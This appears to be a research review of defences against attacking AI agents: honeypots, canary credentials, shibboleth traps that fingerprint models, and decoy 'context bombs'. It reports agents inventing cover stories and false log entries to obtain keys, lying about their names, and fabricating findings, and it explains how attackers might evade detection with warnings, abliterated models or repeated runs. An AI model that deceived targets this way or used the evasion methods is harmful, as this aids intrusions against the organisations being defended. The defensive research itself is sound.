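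Models aren't immune to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But competitors can keep trying after a failure, whereas a defender's first failed attempt may warn the intruder.

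In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used a published prompt injection to ask five models for their names. In 30 attacks, no agent gave its real name. In the 21 attacks where the researchers could fairly judge the agents' suspicions, every agent recognised the injection, and 12 went on to call the machine a honeypot or a trap.

### A form in front of the fake keys

Pasquini and colleagues had more success with decoy services that release fake credentials only after the visitor fills in a form. They call these shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people's pronunciation of one word revealed where they came from. In 14 of 15 attacks by the same five models, the agent entered its real model name in such a form.

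One trap uses MCP, a standard way for AI agents to connect to outside tools. The trap is disguised as a service that holds the keys for installing software at electricity substations. To open a session, the visitor must name the model it runs on, supposedly so the service can send requests to that model. The trap rejects placeholders and the names of retired models, which agents often give instead of the real one.

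When the visitor asks for a substation's keys, the trap requests a log entry for the planned work, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the changes. After accepting the last answer, it gives the visitor fake keys.

No work is planned, so the agent has to invent some. In one attack on an earlier version of the trap, the model Kimi-K3 wrote "All pre-deployment checks passed" in its log entry. When asked to describe the checks, it listed tests of power-line settings, database connections and access permissions. The trap always refused the first answer to that question, and Kimi-K3 then gave a partly different list. It got the keys about a minute after its first request.

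Kimi-K3 told the target a cover story, much as a human intruder might. This differs from confabulation, in which the model would report an invented finding to its operator.

The agent's cover story is evidence of which model wrote it, because models have different writing habits. The defender's software counts sequences of two to five characters in the text, giving less weight to common ones. It compares the result with a stored profile of each known model and picks the closest match.

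### How much a gate reveals

Pasquini and colleagues call any step that requires input from the visitor a gate. A gate's discriminative power, δ, is how much the inputs of two different attackers differ, averaged over all pairs of attackers:

δ(g) = E_{c≠c′} [ TV( g(A_c), g(A_c′) ) ]

Here c and c′ are two different combinations of model and harness, and g(A_c) gives the probability of each input that combination c might supply to gate g. E is the average over pairs. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. δ is 0 if all combinations supply the same inputs with the same probabilities, and 1 if no two combinations ever supply the same input.

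Suppose there are only two models, and the defender looks at how each one begins a log entry:

| Opening of the log entry | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time of the work | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| The reason for the work | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Anything else | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

The differences add up to 120 points, so δ is 0.6. The defender does best by guessing A if the entry opens with the time and B otherwise. If the models are equally common, this guess is right 80% of the time. A majority vote over three independent entries would be right about 88% of the time.

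A login box reveals much less. If A enters "admin" 90% of the time and B 85%, and both otherwise enter "root", δ is only 0.05 and the best guess about which agent it is will be right 52.5% of the time.

The average can be high even when the gate can't separate every pair of models. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If a gate separated 104 of them perfectly and the last pair not at all, δ would be 0.99, but the defender could only guess between those two models.

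Pasquini and colleagues couldn't calculate δ directly, since nobody knows the full range of what a model might write. They had Claude Opus 5 design traps, then attacked the traps with several models. Another agent tried to sort the records by attacker, and the researchers interviewed the attacking agents about whether they had suspected a trap. They used the results to revise each design.

### Names and writing habits

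The main experiment tested 15 models on seven kinds of task, such as collecting credentials or getting in unnoticed. Besides the MCP trap, it included a fake approval desk that uses A2A, a standard for communication between agents. The ranges below cover three tests: one where the software had already seen every harness and task, one with an unfamiliar harness, and one with an unfamiliar task. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

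| Trap | Stated name only | Writing only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| A2A | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |

Most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their real names. The writing adds just two or three points because the software uses it only when the agent gives no acceptable name.

Agents often gave several names. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one attack, Claude Sonnet 5 tried six retired models' names before giving its own. The software therefore takes the first name that looks valid and isn't on a list of commonly borrowed ones. Across the traps that ask for a name, this identified the model correctly in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% for taking the first name.

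A separate trap identifies the harness without asking for any information. It leaks three fake credentials in a log. Different harnesses hide different kinds of secrets from the model, so the credential the agent uses helps narrow down the harness. The trap also delays one reply by 150 seconds to test how the harness handles a slow command, and checks whether the harness runs several requests at once.

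This identified the right harness out of four in 92% of attacks, using rules that Pasquini and colleagues had written beforehand. But the identification rested on strong evidence in only 44% of attacks. In another 47%, it relied on weaker signs that the model's own choices could also have produced. Claude Code was the only harness that ran Claude Opus 5, so some of its distinguishing signs might have come from the model.

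### When agents lie about their names

Pasquini and colleagues then instructed six models to give another model's name. The agents gave the false name in 92% of attacks, and the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method did no better because it uses the stated name whenever that name is acceptable.

The writing still identified the right model in 77% of attacks, compared with 81% when the agents weren't told to lie. But this test was narrower than the main experiment, in which the same six models averaged 53% on writing alone across the MCP and A2A traps. Here, every attack had the same task and targeted the A2A trap, and each model ran in only one harness. The researchers told the agents to hide only their names, so we don't know how well the method would work against an attacker who also tried to disguise its writing.

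To fix this, the software can accept an agent's claimed model name only if it has a writing profile for that model. This raised accuracy against the lying agents from 8% to 79%, but it worked because none of the three false names belonged to a model with a profile. The software would still accept a false claim to be one of the other 14 profiled models.

If the defender looked for a mismatch between the name an agent gives and its writing, honest agents would often appear to be lying. In the main experiment, the writing alone pointed to the wrong model about half the time.

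### What the form adds to an alarm

Like any honeypot, a shibboleth trap can raise an alarm before the agent writes anything. The form mainly helps to identify the intruder afterward.

An agent can be identified this way even if it isn't overconfident, as long as it thinks the keys might be real and is willing to invent a record to get them. Better calibration might therefore make little difference for an attacker with little to lose, but a model that refused to forge records would reveal less.

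In the nine attacks so far where suspicion could be judged fairly, no agent treated the form's request for its model's name as hostile during the attack. In interviews afterwards, two of the nine cited the request as a reason for suspicion.

Knowing which model an attacker used could help a defender report the attack to the company hosting that model, which may be able to find the account and ban it. This won't help if the attacker runs an open model on their own computer. The identification could also be wrong, especially if the agent gave a false model name, and send investigators to the wrong company.

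Identifying rare models has the same base-rate problem as raising alarms. Suppose one attack in 100 uses a certain model, and the software recognises it 90% of the time but also wrongly attributes 1% of other attacks to it. In 1,000 attacks, the software would identify that model correctly 9 times and wrongly about 10 times.

### Unknown and retrained models

The writing classifier always picks a model it knows, so it mislabels unknown models. An agent's stated name can still identify them. In a small public deployment, a trap identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which Pasquini and colleagues had tested. However, the defence against false names would have rejected that answer because the software had no profile for the model. A defender who checks for false names may therefore miss new models.

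Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested the detection of unknown models more directly, using the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models as they browsed Wikipedia and Amazon. They left each model out of the training data in turn and checked whether the software could flag it as unfamiliar. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was above 0.60 for most models and ranged from 0.38 to 0.84.

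The classifier based on clicks and timing was much better with familiar models, but its accuracy fell to near chance when the harness changed. In the study by Pasquini and colleagues, the writing-based method lost at most four points on an unfamiliar harness. This suggests that prose may reveal more about the model itself than clicks and timing do.

Neither study tested an attacker who had retrained a model, which could change the writing habits that a profile records. Pasquini and colleagues can add a model to their system from a few recorded attacks, without retraining the classifier, so keeping up with public releases should be fairly easy. They can't do this in advance for a private model, but a defender could save the text from one intrusion as the profile of an unnamed attacker and look for similar text in later ones.

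### Legitimate agents that fill in the form

A fingerprint identifies the software but not what it is being used for. The agents that Lugoloobi and colleagues identified were shopping and looking up facts. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a similar system for identifying browsing agents, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by their network traffic and behaviour on a page. If a company's own assistant and an intruder both use Kimi-K3, they will probably write in much the same way.

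Pasquini and colleagues tested only attacking agents, so we don't know how often a legitimate agent would fill in the form. It might well, since Ghifiardi's legitimate agent used a canary key it didn't need. The form could even make the trap look like an ordinary part of the company's procedures.

The content of the log entry may be more useful than its style. The defender knows that no work is planned at the substation, so an entry describing work there is false, whoever wrote it. A legitimate assistant could ask its user what to write, or give up. If it invents an entry to get keys that nobody gave it, the company has reason to investigate even if there is no intruder.

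The company would still need to know whose agent it was. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry IDs that others can verify cryptographically. A company could then quickly recognise its own assistant in an alert, although an intruder who had hijacked the assistant would have the same ID.

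## Attackers that are told to expect honeypots

Most of the attacking agents described so far had no warning about decoys or only a vague one. Roh and colleagues, for example, told theirs to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. They gave this advice even in the runs without a defence, so their results don't show how much it helped. *Rouxii*, a September 2026 study from the Technical University of Denmark, measured the effect of a much more detailed warning by running the same agent with and without it.

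### The same evidence, with and without an explanation

In the study, a language model chose which services on a target machine to examine, and fixed programs examined them. The model then labelled each service as real, absent or a honeypot. The study compared two groups of agents that differed only in the help they got with this labelling. One group saw only the programs' raw output. For the other, the software also flagged known signs of honeypots in that output, and the prompt included a rule for turning those signs into a verdict.

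The target had 11 set-ups. Its remote-login service was real, a honeypot or absent, and each of two industrial honeypots was present or absent. The researchers left out the combination in which all three were absent. Three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters attacked each set-up 12 times under each prompt, producing 792 of the study's 1,544 reports. The rest came from two other agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, run for comparison.

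| Honeypot service | Identified without the warning | Identified with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Web page | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (99.5%) |
| Industrial protocols | 9 of 648 (1%) | 623 of 648 (96%) |
| All | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

In each of the 12 passes through the set-ups, the unwarned group identified at most 24% of the honeypots, and the warned group identified at least 94%.

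Both groups had nearly the same evidence. The programs found at least one known sign of a honeypot in 1,232 of the 1,237 services that agents judged to be real or a honeypot without the warning, and in 1,247 of 1,252 with it. *Rouxii* concludes that detection depends on how the prompt frames the evidence, since the unwarned agents had the signs but didn't read them as deception.

The prompt supplied more than "framing", though. The unwarned agents already had "honeypot" as one of their three possible answers, but they didn't know what a particular response meant. The results by service fit this explanation. Unwarned agents did fairly well on remote login, which is common in training data, and almost never recognised the industrial honeypots, which imitate much rarer equipment. The 97% therefore mainly shows that a model can apply a list of signs once software has picked them out.

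The low score without a warning isn't evidence of overconfidence either, because nobody asked the agents how sure they were. If the agents simply lacked knowledge, a stronger model might recognise the same honeypots without help, but *Rouxii* tested none of the leading models.

Whatever the explanation, an attacker can make this fix with a longer prompt and no retraining. The warning also made agents less likely to mistake the real remote-login service for a honeypot, which they did in 7 of 142 cases without it and 1 of 142 (0.7%) with it. But the test included no real industrial equipment. An agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have identified all of the fakes, and the researchers couldn't have detected that it would also mislabel real equipment.

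PentestGPT, which had no such warning, identified 11% of the honeypots. It reached a verdict in 382 of 1,008 cases, got stuck in 511, and in the other 115 reported a finding about a service it had never contacted. Counts of fabricated findings by an attacking agent are rare, and none of these would have left a trace in a honeypot's log.

### Honeypots without a published description

The honeypots in *Rouxii* were free, widely used programs, and earlier researchers had published signs that identify them. Maintainers can remove a sign once it is published, but operators don't always install the new version. *Rouxii* cites an internet-wide scan that found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which hadn't been updated for at least 31 months. A warned agent would probably do well against many honeypots now in use.

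A list of published honeypot signs is less useful against a decoy that nobody has described. When Wang and colleagues set the warned agent from *Rouxii* against AgentSnare's fake computer, the agent spent 39.6% of its tool calls on the decoy, compared with 37.7% for PentestGPT on the same model. It also made more claims of success based on planted evidence (236 versus 166), although these were a smaller share of its total claims than of PentestGPT's. Because these were two different agents, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, but it suggests that knowing about honeypots in general won't keep an agent out of an unfamiliar one.

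*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) tested a wider range of honeypots run by language models. It used 16 small web applications, including a forum, a shopping cart and a login service. Each application had a honeypot version, in which one of five inexpensive models answered the attacker's requests based on a description of the application, and two real versions, one with an exploitable weakness and one without.

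Four agents attacked them, each with a specific goal such as deleting a table from the application's database. In the prompt, Vero and colleagues warned the agents that the application might be a honeypot and that staying in one would reveal their methods. They instructed the agents to report a suspected honeypot and leave. To measure how much the warning hindered attacks on the real applications, they also ran the agents on those applications without it.

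| Attacking agent | Honeypots recognised | Break-ins to weak real applications, no warning | Same, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 60% | 59% |
| Simple agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 55% | 69% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | 24% | 75% | 79% |

The agents recognised simpler, scripted honeypots far more often than those run by language models, and left them sooner, after an average of 31 requests compared with 79. On average, an attacking agent cost about 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypot it attacked.

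Using a language model isn't enough to disguise a honeypot. Trapster, an existing honeypot program, has a version that uses a language model but passes it little of each request. Gemini CLI recognised that version as a honeypot 99% of the time.

Honeypots that tried to influence the attacker were also easier to recognise. Average detection rose from 24% to 45% when the researchers told the honeypot's model to persuade intruders that the application was secure, and to 50% when they told it to slip instructions into its replies. A defender who only wants an alarm can avoid this by having the honeypot only imitate the application.

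The two studies differ in their warnings as well as their honeypots, so the whole difference between 97% and 24% shouldn't be credited to better honeypots. Vero and colleagues told their agents that a honeypot was possible, but didn't give them a list of signs or a rule for reaching a verdict. An attacker who had studied many honeypots run by language models might write a better warning, and stronger attacking models have come out since these tests. A fair comparison would test the same agent with each kind of warning against each kind of honeypot.

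### The cost of being suspicious

A warned attacker may avoid real assets as well as fake ones. If so, the warning helps the defender even when it leads to fewer alarms. The evidence for this benefit is weak so far.

In the tests by Vero and colleagues, the warning didn't reduce the average rate of break-ins to real applications. Two agents did slightly worse with it and two did better. When the agents were also told to stay hidden, the average returned to 75%, the same as with no warning.

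Unlike the other agents, Gemini CLI often mistook real applications for honeypots. In tests where the researchers varied how much it knew about the application, it called 26 to 32% of the real ones honeypots and recognised only 33 to 45% of the actual honeypots, so its reports carried little information. If 20% of all targets are honeypots, a honeypot report from this agent, given full information about the application, would raise the probability that the target is a honeypot to only about 24%. With the error rates in *Rouxii*, a report would raise that probability to 97%.

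Even so, Gemini CLI broke into 85 to 89% of the real applications that had a weakness. If the researchers tested the vulnerable and secure versions equally often, most of its false suspicions must have been about the secure ones. The agent may have failed to get in and wrongly concluded that the target was a honeypot. The attacker loses nothing by giving up on a target that the agent couldn't have broken into.

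*Rouxii* comes closer to measuring avoidance directly, by asking agents for their next step before and after a reminder that honeypots were present. Of the services they had first wanted to attack, agents given the detailed warning avoided 40% after the reminder, and the others avoided 23%. These figures combine real services with honeypots. If the extra 17 points were all honeypots, the added caution didn't make the attacker miss any more real targets. Most of them probably were honeypots, since the warned group mistook the real service for one only once.

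Mistakes of this kind do happen elsewhere. In Tracebit's trials of canary credentials, for instance, an agent's report wrongly labelled real assets as canaries.

### Deciding whether to stay

An attacker with many targets has to decide where to spend its money, and it can do that without being certain about any one target. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 machines to choose from, of which 8 were honeypots and 12 were real machines with known weaknesses. The agent ran on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, and had a budget of $1 to $5 for using the model.

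The agent had two automated checks, one to run from outside a machine and one to run after getting in. The outside check gave each machine a score, b, from 0 to 1 for how genuine it looked. The agent rejected any machine that scored below 0.5, and ranked the others by

bV − (1 − b)P

Here V is the severity of the machine's weakness, also from 0 to 1, and P is a penalty for entering a honeypot. A machine also dropped in the ranking as the agent spent money on it, so the agent didn't keep returning to one difficult target. Once inside a machine, the agent used the second check to decide whether to continue or leave.

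The outside check rejected 4 of the 8 honeypots and none of the 12 real machines. The inside check was right about all 16 machines it examined, partly because Xie and colleagues had configured the laboratory's honeypots and real machines to differ in what the check measured.

Leaving early saved most of the money that an agent would otherwise have wasted on a honeypot. An agent that never stopped spent an average of 50 cents on each honeypot it entered, compared with 4 cents for one that used the inside check. The table compares the full method with two simpler ones.

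| | Random choice | Equal budget for each machine | Both checks and the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real machines confirmed with $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| Real machines confirmed with $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |
| Honeypot entry rate with $3 | 58% | 63% | 41% |
| Honeypot entry rate with $5 | 58% | 63% | 58% |

The agent could break into only four of the real machines, so 3.66 is close to the maximum. But each figure is an average of three runs. With a $5 budget, the full method confirmed 11 real machines in total and the equal-budget method confirmed 9, a difference that could be due to chance. With $1, each of the three methods confirmed one real machine in three runs.

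The last row matters most for a tripwire. With $5 to spend, the agent that checked for honeypots entered them at the same rate as the one that chose at random. After dealing with the most promising machines, it had money left to try the doubtful ones. It then recognised the honeypots quickly and left, but a defender who receives an alert at entry would already know the agent had been there.

This willingness to enter comes partly from the penalty. Xie and colleagues set P at 0.438, based on the average amount of money that a honeypot wasted under a simpler stopping rule. Their agent therefore treats a honeypot as an expense and ignores the danger of getting caught. Leaving aside what the agent has already spent, a machine is worth entering if

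b > P / (V + P)

For a weakness with a severity of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.33. A machine needs 0.5 to pass the outside check, so the penalty never rules out a machine that passes. If the attacker feared detection enough to set P at 9, the threshold would rise to 0.91, and the agent would set off fewer alarms but skip more real machines. Similarly, in the decoy game, a strict check is worthwhile only for an attacker with a lot to lose.

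### Recognition before or after the alarm

Both groups in *Rouxii* examined every honeypot service before judging it. Inside a company network, that examination is enough to raise an alarm, so an agent can set off alarms even if it identifies 97% of the honeypots. Telling the agent to expect honeypots would mainly deprive the defender of the delay and diversion that follow if the agent stays.

On the public internet, however, automated scans reach honeypots all the time, so the defender needs to see a more telling action, such as an attempted login. A warned attacker may be less likely to take such an action, as warned people were in the Tularosa study.

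Some agents might attack a service even after labelling it a honeypot. In *Rouxii*, agents who had been reminded that honeypots were present still recommended attacking 27% of the services they had labelled honeypots when they had no detailed warning, and 21% when they had one. The warned agents made more of these recommendations in total, 225 compared with 53, because they had identified many more honeypots. The agents were answering a question in a laboratory where getting caught had no consequences, so these figures may overstate what a cautious attacker would do.

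A warning could affect canary credentials more than honeypots. An agent has to contact a honeypot to examine it, but it can usually read a planted key without setting off an alarm, then decide not to use it. The agent may also have fewer clues, since the system around the key is real and shows none of the usual signs of a honeypot. None of the three studies of warned agents included a canary credential inside a genuine system. Ghifiardi planted one in a working service but reported no test with a warned agent.

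## Tracebit's trials: nine kinds of trap against seven models

Tracebit tests its decoys, or canaries, by letting AI agents attack an invented company on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The company's account contains working code, backups and stored secrets, with the canaries hidden among them. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) covers 773 attacks by seven models.

### An invented company to attack

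Each agent got the same instructions, a login with few permissions and two hours to work. It could exploit real weaknesses to reach any of nine objectives, which involved accessing protected data, running code or gaining more permissions. A run counted as a success if the agent reached at least one objective.

Tracebit puts about 300 resources in each copy of the account. Its most elaborate version imitates a pharmaceutical company. Without decoys, an agent typically needs 15 to 20 minutes to take it over completely.

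The baseline accounts in the October trials already contained ordinary canaries, so the comparison shows what the new traps added beyond those canaries. Tracebit ran each model against the baseline, each of the nine traps separately, and all nine together. This gave 77 combinations, with about ten runs of each.

The seven models were GPT-5.6 Cyber, GLM 5.3, and versions of Astra, Opus, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Tracebit used GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro in a November follow-up, and probably used the same versions in the October trials. Tracebit's summary doesn't specify the version of Opus.

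### The traps

Tracebit's fuller page, *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, lists all nine traps. Most of them give the agent work that leads nowhere. Staged encryption draws it into cracking encrypted material, and a slow recovery service makes it wait and retry. In one run, a decoy service gave GLM 825 pages made from the same six fragments, and GLM identified the service as effectively endless. In a different trap, GLM wrote "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." That remark sounds overconfident, though Tracebit didn't ask the agents how sure they were of anything.

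One trap uses a fake security test report to steer agents away from real targets. Another, called Grandstanding, is meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

Grandstanding is unusual because it could let a defender read claims an agent normally makes only to its operator. If the agent described its access to a decoy, the defender could compare the description with the system's records and spot any exaggeration. Tracebit scored the trials on objectives, time and cost, not on whether the agents' disclosures were true.

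### From 70 successes to 13

| | Ordinary canaries only | With all nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model cost per objective, six models | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The traps' effect differed between models. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs and in none of 40 runs with the traps. The other three models succeeded in all 31 baseline runs. With the traps, Astra succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10.

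With about ten runs per model, only large differences are informative. By the Wilson method that Ghifiardi used, the true success rate could be as high as 9% after no successes in 40 runs, and as high as 28% after none in 10. Opus and GLM are too close to rank. Even Astra's lead over Opus is uncertain, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the two models were equally good.

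Tracebit excluded runs that ended because the model refused, the provider blocked it or something broke. A refusal would otherwise have looked like a success for the traps. The results therefore describe attackers whose models cooperate.

Two features of the set-up could make the traps look stronger than they are. An agent that ran out of time counted as a failure, so a longer limit might have produced more successful attacks. Tracebit also says that, while building the test range, it found agents completing attacks that its scoring software missed. Any such errors that remained would matter most if the traps pushed agents onto unusual routes.

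### A false report about real targets

The fake security report was nearly as effective alone as all nine traps together, at least against the weaker models. Tracebit wrote a report that listed resources with real weaknesses and labelled them as canaries. With this report alone, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 in the baseline. Some agents believed the warning and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

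Here the agents believed planted evidence, but their mistake made them too cautious. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* proposed the same kind of trick, making real systems look like traps. An agent might avoid a labelled canary because it fears an alarm, or because a canary contains nothing worth stealing. An agent that gives up early also has fewer chances to touch a real canary, so the report could both protect the targets and reduce the number of alarms.

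In Tracebit's trials, the trick backfired with Astra, which reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. Tracebit doesn't establish why, but the report lists exploitable resources, and an agent that doubts the labels can use it to find targets.

A defender also has to know which resources are vulnerable to list them, and fixing them instead would presumably work at least as well. The report would be more useful for assets whose weaknesses the defender hasn't found. A company could label its most valuable databases as canaries without knowing how an intruder might get in, but Tracebit tested only weaknesses it had planted.

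### Delay and cost

Traps that fail to stop an agent can still slow it down. With all nine in place, Astra's average run lasted 81 minutes instead of 9. Its model cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77, and the number of objectives it reached fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The 81 minutes include any time it spent working after reaching an objective, so they don't measure how long the traps delayed its first success.

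The effect of staged encryption on GLM is easier to interpret. GLM reached an objective in all 10 runs both with and without this trap, but its average time to the first one rose from 4 minutes to 31. The extra 27 minutes help a defender only if someone has received an alarm and acts on it.

Time comparisons are less reliable when a trap also stops some runs, because the average covers only the runs that succeeded. Suppose five runs take 5 minutes each and five take 25, for an average of 15. A trap that stops all five slow runs and delays the fast ones by 3 minutes lowers the average to 8, even though it hindered every run.

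Tracebit advertises a 23-fold rise in the cost per objective. Much of this rise comes from dividing the total cost by fewer completed objectives. Astra's cost per run rose about fourfold, but its cost per objective rose nearly ninefold, from about $2.30 to $19.80, because it also completed fewer than half as many objectives.

A bill of $31 is still too low to deter an attacker who expects to steal a customer database. The traps also cost the defender little, since they are fixed and don't use a language model to answer the attacker.

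Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel. If GLM succeeds in 20% of runs, an attacker who launches ten independent runs has an 89% chance of at least one success. Repeating the attack can make up for lost time, but it also makes it harder to stay hidden because each run is another chance to touch a canary.

### The same traps in another harness

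In November Tracebit tested the nine traps against AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, using all the models except Opus. Agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without traps or canaries, and in 11 of 59 with both. The baseline had no ordinary canaries this time, so the drop reflects the combined effect of canaries and traps.

| Model | October: successes with all traps | ARTEX: successes with all traps | ARTEX: median time to first canary touch |
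|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12 min 36 s |
| Opus | 3 of 10 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLM | 2 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 2 min 43 s |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 min 31 s |
| Kimi | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 min 54 s |
| Qwen | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 min 6 s |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 min 46 s |

Astra went from the most successful model, at 8 of 10, to the least, at 0 of 10. That difference is far too large to be chance. ARTEX itself was not the obstacle, because only two baseline runs failed across all six models. Tracebit doesn't explain the result. Perhaps one of ARTEX's agents treated a trap as real and passed its conclusion to the others as fact, or the agents used their two hours differently.

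The smaller changes for the other models could be noise. But Astra's result suggests that a model's resistance to deception depends partly on the software around it, so an attacker could gain or lose that resistance by changing the software.

### How often the alarm came first

Most of these figures concern diversion and delay. Tracebit's earlier work is more informative about detection. In a benchmark the company published in June 2026, ten models made 951 attacks on a similar account. (The October study also compares 26 models, but on how often they gain privileges, not on how often they set off canaries.)

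Agents that gained full administrator access took an average of 14 minutes. Brucato reports that in 95.9% of these runs, a canary raised an alarm before the agent's first critical action, with a median warning of 8 minutes. The percentage covers only these runs, so it isn't the detection rate for all 951 attacks.

According to Tracebit, agents first touched a canary after a median of under two minutes. Telling them that deception might be present cut full takeovers from 20% to 3%, so on this test the warning hurt the attackers far more than it helped them.

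In *Context bombs*, Cox (2026) called the June results both reassuring and sobering. Eight minutes is enough for an automatic block like Ghifiardi's, but very little time for a person who has to notice the alert, identify the login responsible and disable it.

The available time may shrink as models improve. In the October baseline, 41 of 71 runs reached an objective within five minutes. Some of those objectives were easier than gaining administrator access, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 14-minute average in June. But in Tracebit's chart of 26 models, gaining privileges was rare among early releases and became routine for several newer ones.

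In *Context Bombs* (July 2026), Tracebit tried to stop attackers at the moment of detection. It put a short text on a sensitive subject in a canary, so that reading the text would trigger the model's safety training or the provider's filters. Five models made 152 attacks. On average, the share of runs that gained administrator access fell from 57% without the canary to 5% with it, and the share that completed any attack fell from 91% to 15%.

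Every attack that succeeded in the accounts with this canary also raised an alert. This is good evidence that a decoy can detect an agent without stopping it, though it rests on few cases. If half of the 152 runs had the canary, a 15% success rate means about 11 successful attacks.

These trials included no legitimate users, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Tracebit's canary secrets raise an alarm when anyone reads them. The company argues that an attacker is likely to read every stored secret, while an agent fixing a fault reads only the one it needs. Intezer's alerts showed that some legitimate agents are less careful than that.

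### Whether newer models escape

Tracebit says it has already found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in models' training data before long. The company sells defences, so it has a commercial reason to say they need constant updating. It has announced raising $25 million and is building the October traps into its products. But it published results unfavourable to those products, such as Astra's 8 successes in 10 runs and the fake report that sped Astra up.

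The evidence for a trend is mixed. Astra's results support it in the October trials and contradict it in the ARTEX trials. In the July test, the two most capable attackers, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were the most affected, and neither gained administrator access in any run with the canary. That trap relied on safeguards against dangerous subjects, which can be stricter in stronger models, so the result is weak evidence of whether those models are easily fooled.

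An attacker could avoid such safeguards by using an "abliterated" model, one altered to remove its refusals. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports on 82 attacks using Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and altered versions of it. The altered versions gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs, compared with 20.5% for the original. Tracebit also built a trap that stopped both the original and the altered versions without relying on a refusal. Removing refusals seems to have made this model less capable, but this may not hold for larger models or more careful alterations.

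The ARTEX trials give the best comparison of detection between newer and older models. GPT-6 Astra took a median of more than 12 minutes to touch a canary, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, from the previous generation, took about a minute and a half. Each model touched a canary in all ten of its runs. Cyber is a specialised version, so the difference in time may not be due to model age.

A later alarm can be a serious loss. Astra's average run in the October baseline lasted 9 minutes, so if it took 12 minutes to touch a canary in an account without the extra traps, the alarm would often come after the damage. The two figures come from different harnesses, and the agents in the ARTEX runs also had traps to explore, so Astra may have touched canaries much sooner in October.

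Detection is still likely to outlast diversion. Once an agent has read about the fake security report, it can ignore the next one and go straight to the real targets. An agent that has read about canaries still doesn't know which of 20 stored secrets is fake, and if it has to open them to find out, opening the fake one sets off the alarm. To avoid detection, it would have to leave secrets unread, including real ones it needs.

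This protection depends on the canary looking ordinary before anyone opens it. Tracebit warns that AI can process enough information about an account to spot decoys that don't fit in, and calls offensive AI agents "an existential threat" to a company like its own. An agent that could do this reliably would skip the canary and read the rest. A future trial would then show more agents reaching administrator access without setting off an earlier alarm, which happened in about 4% of takeovers in June.
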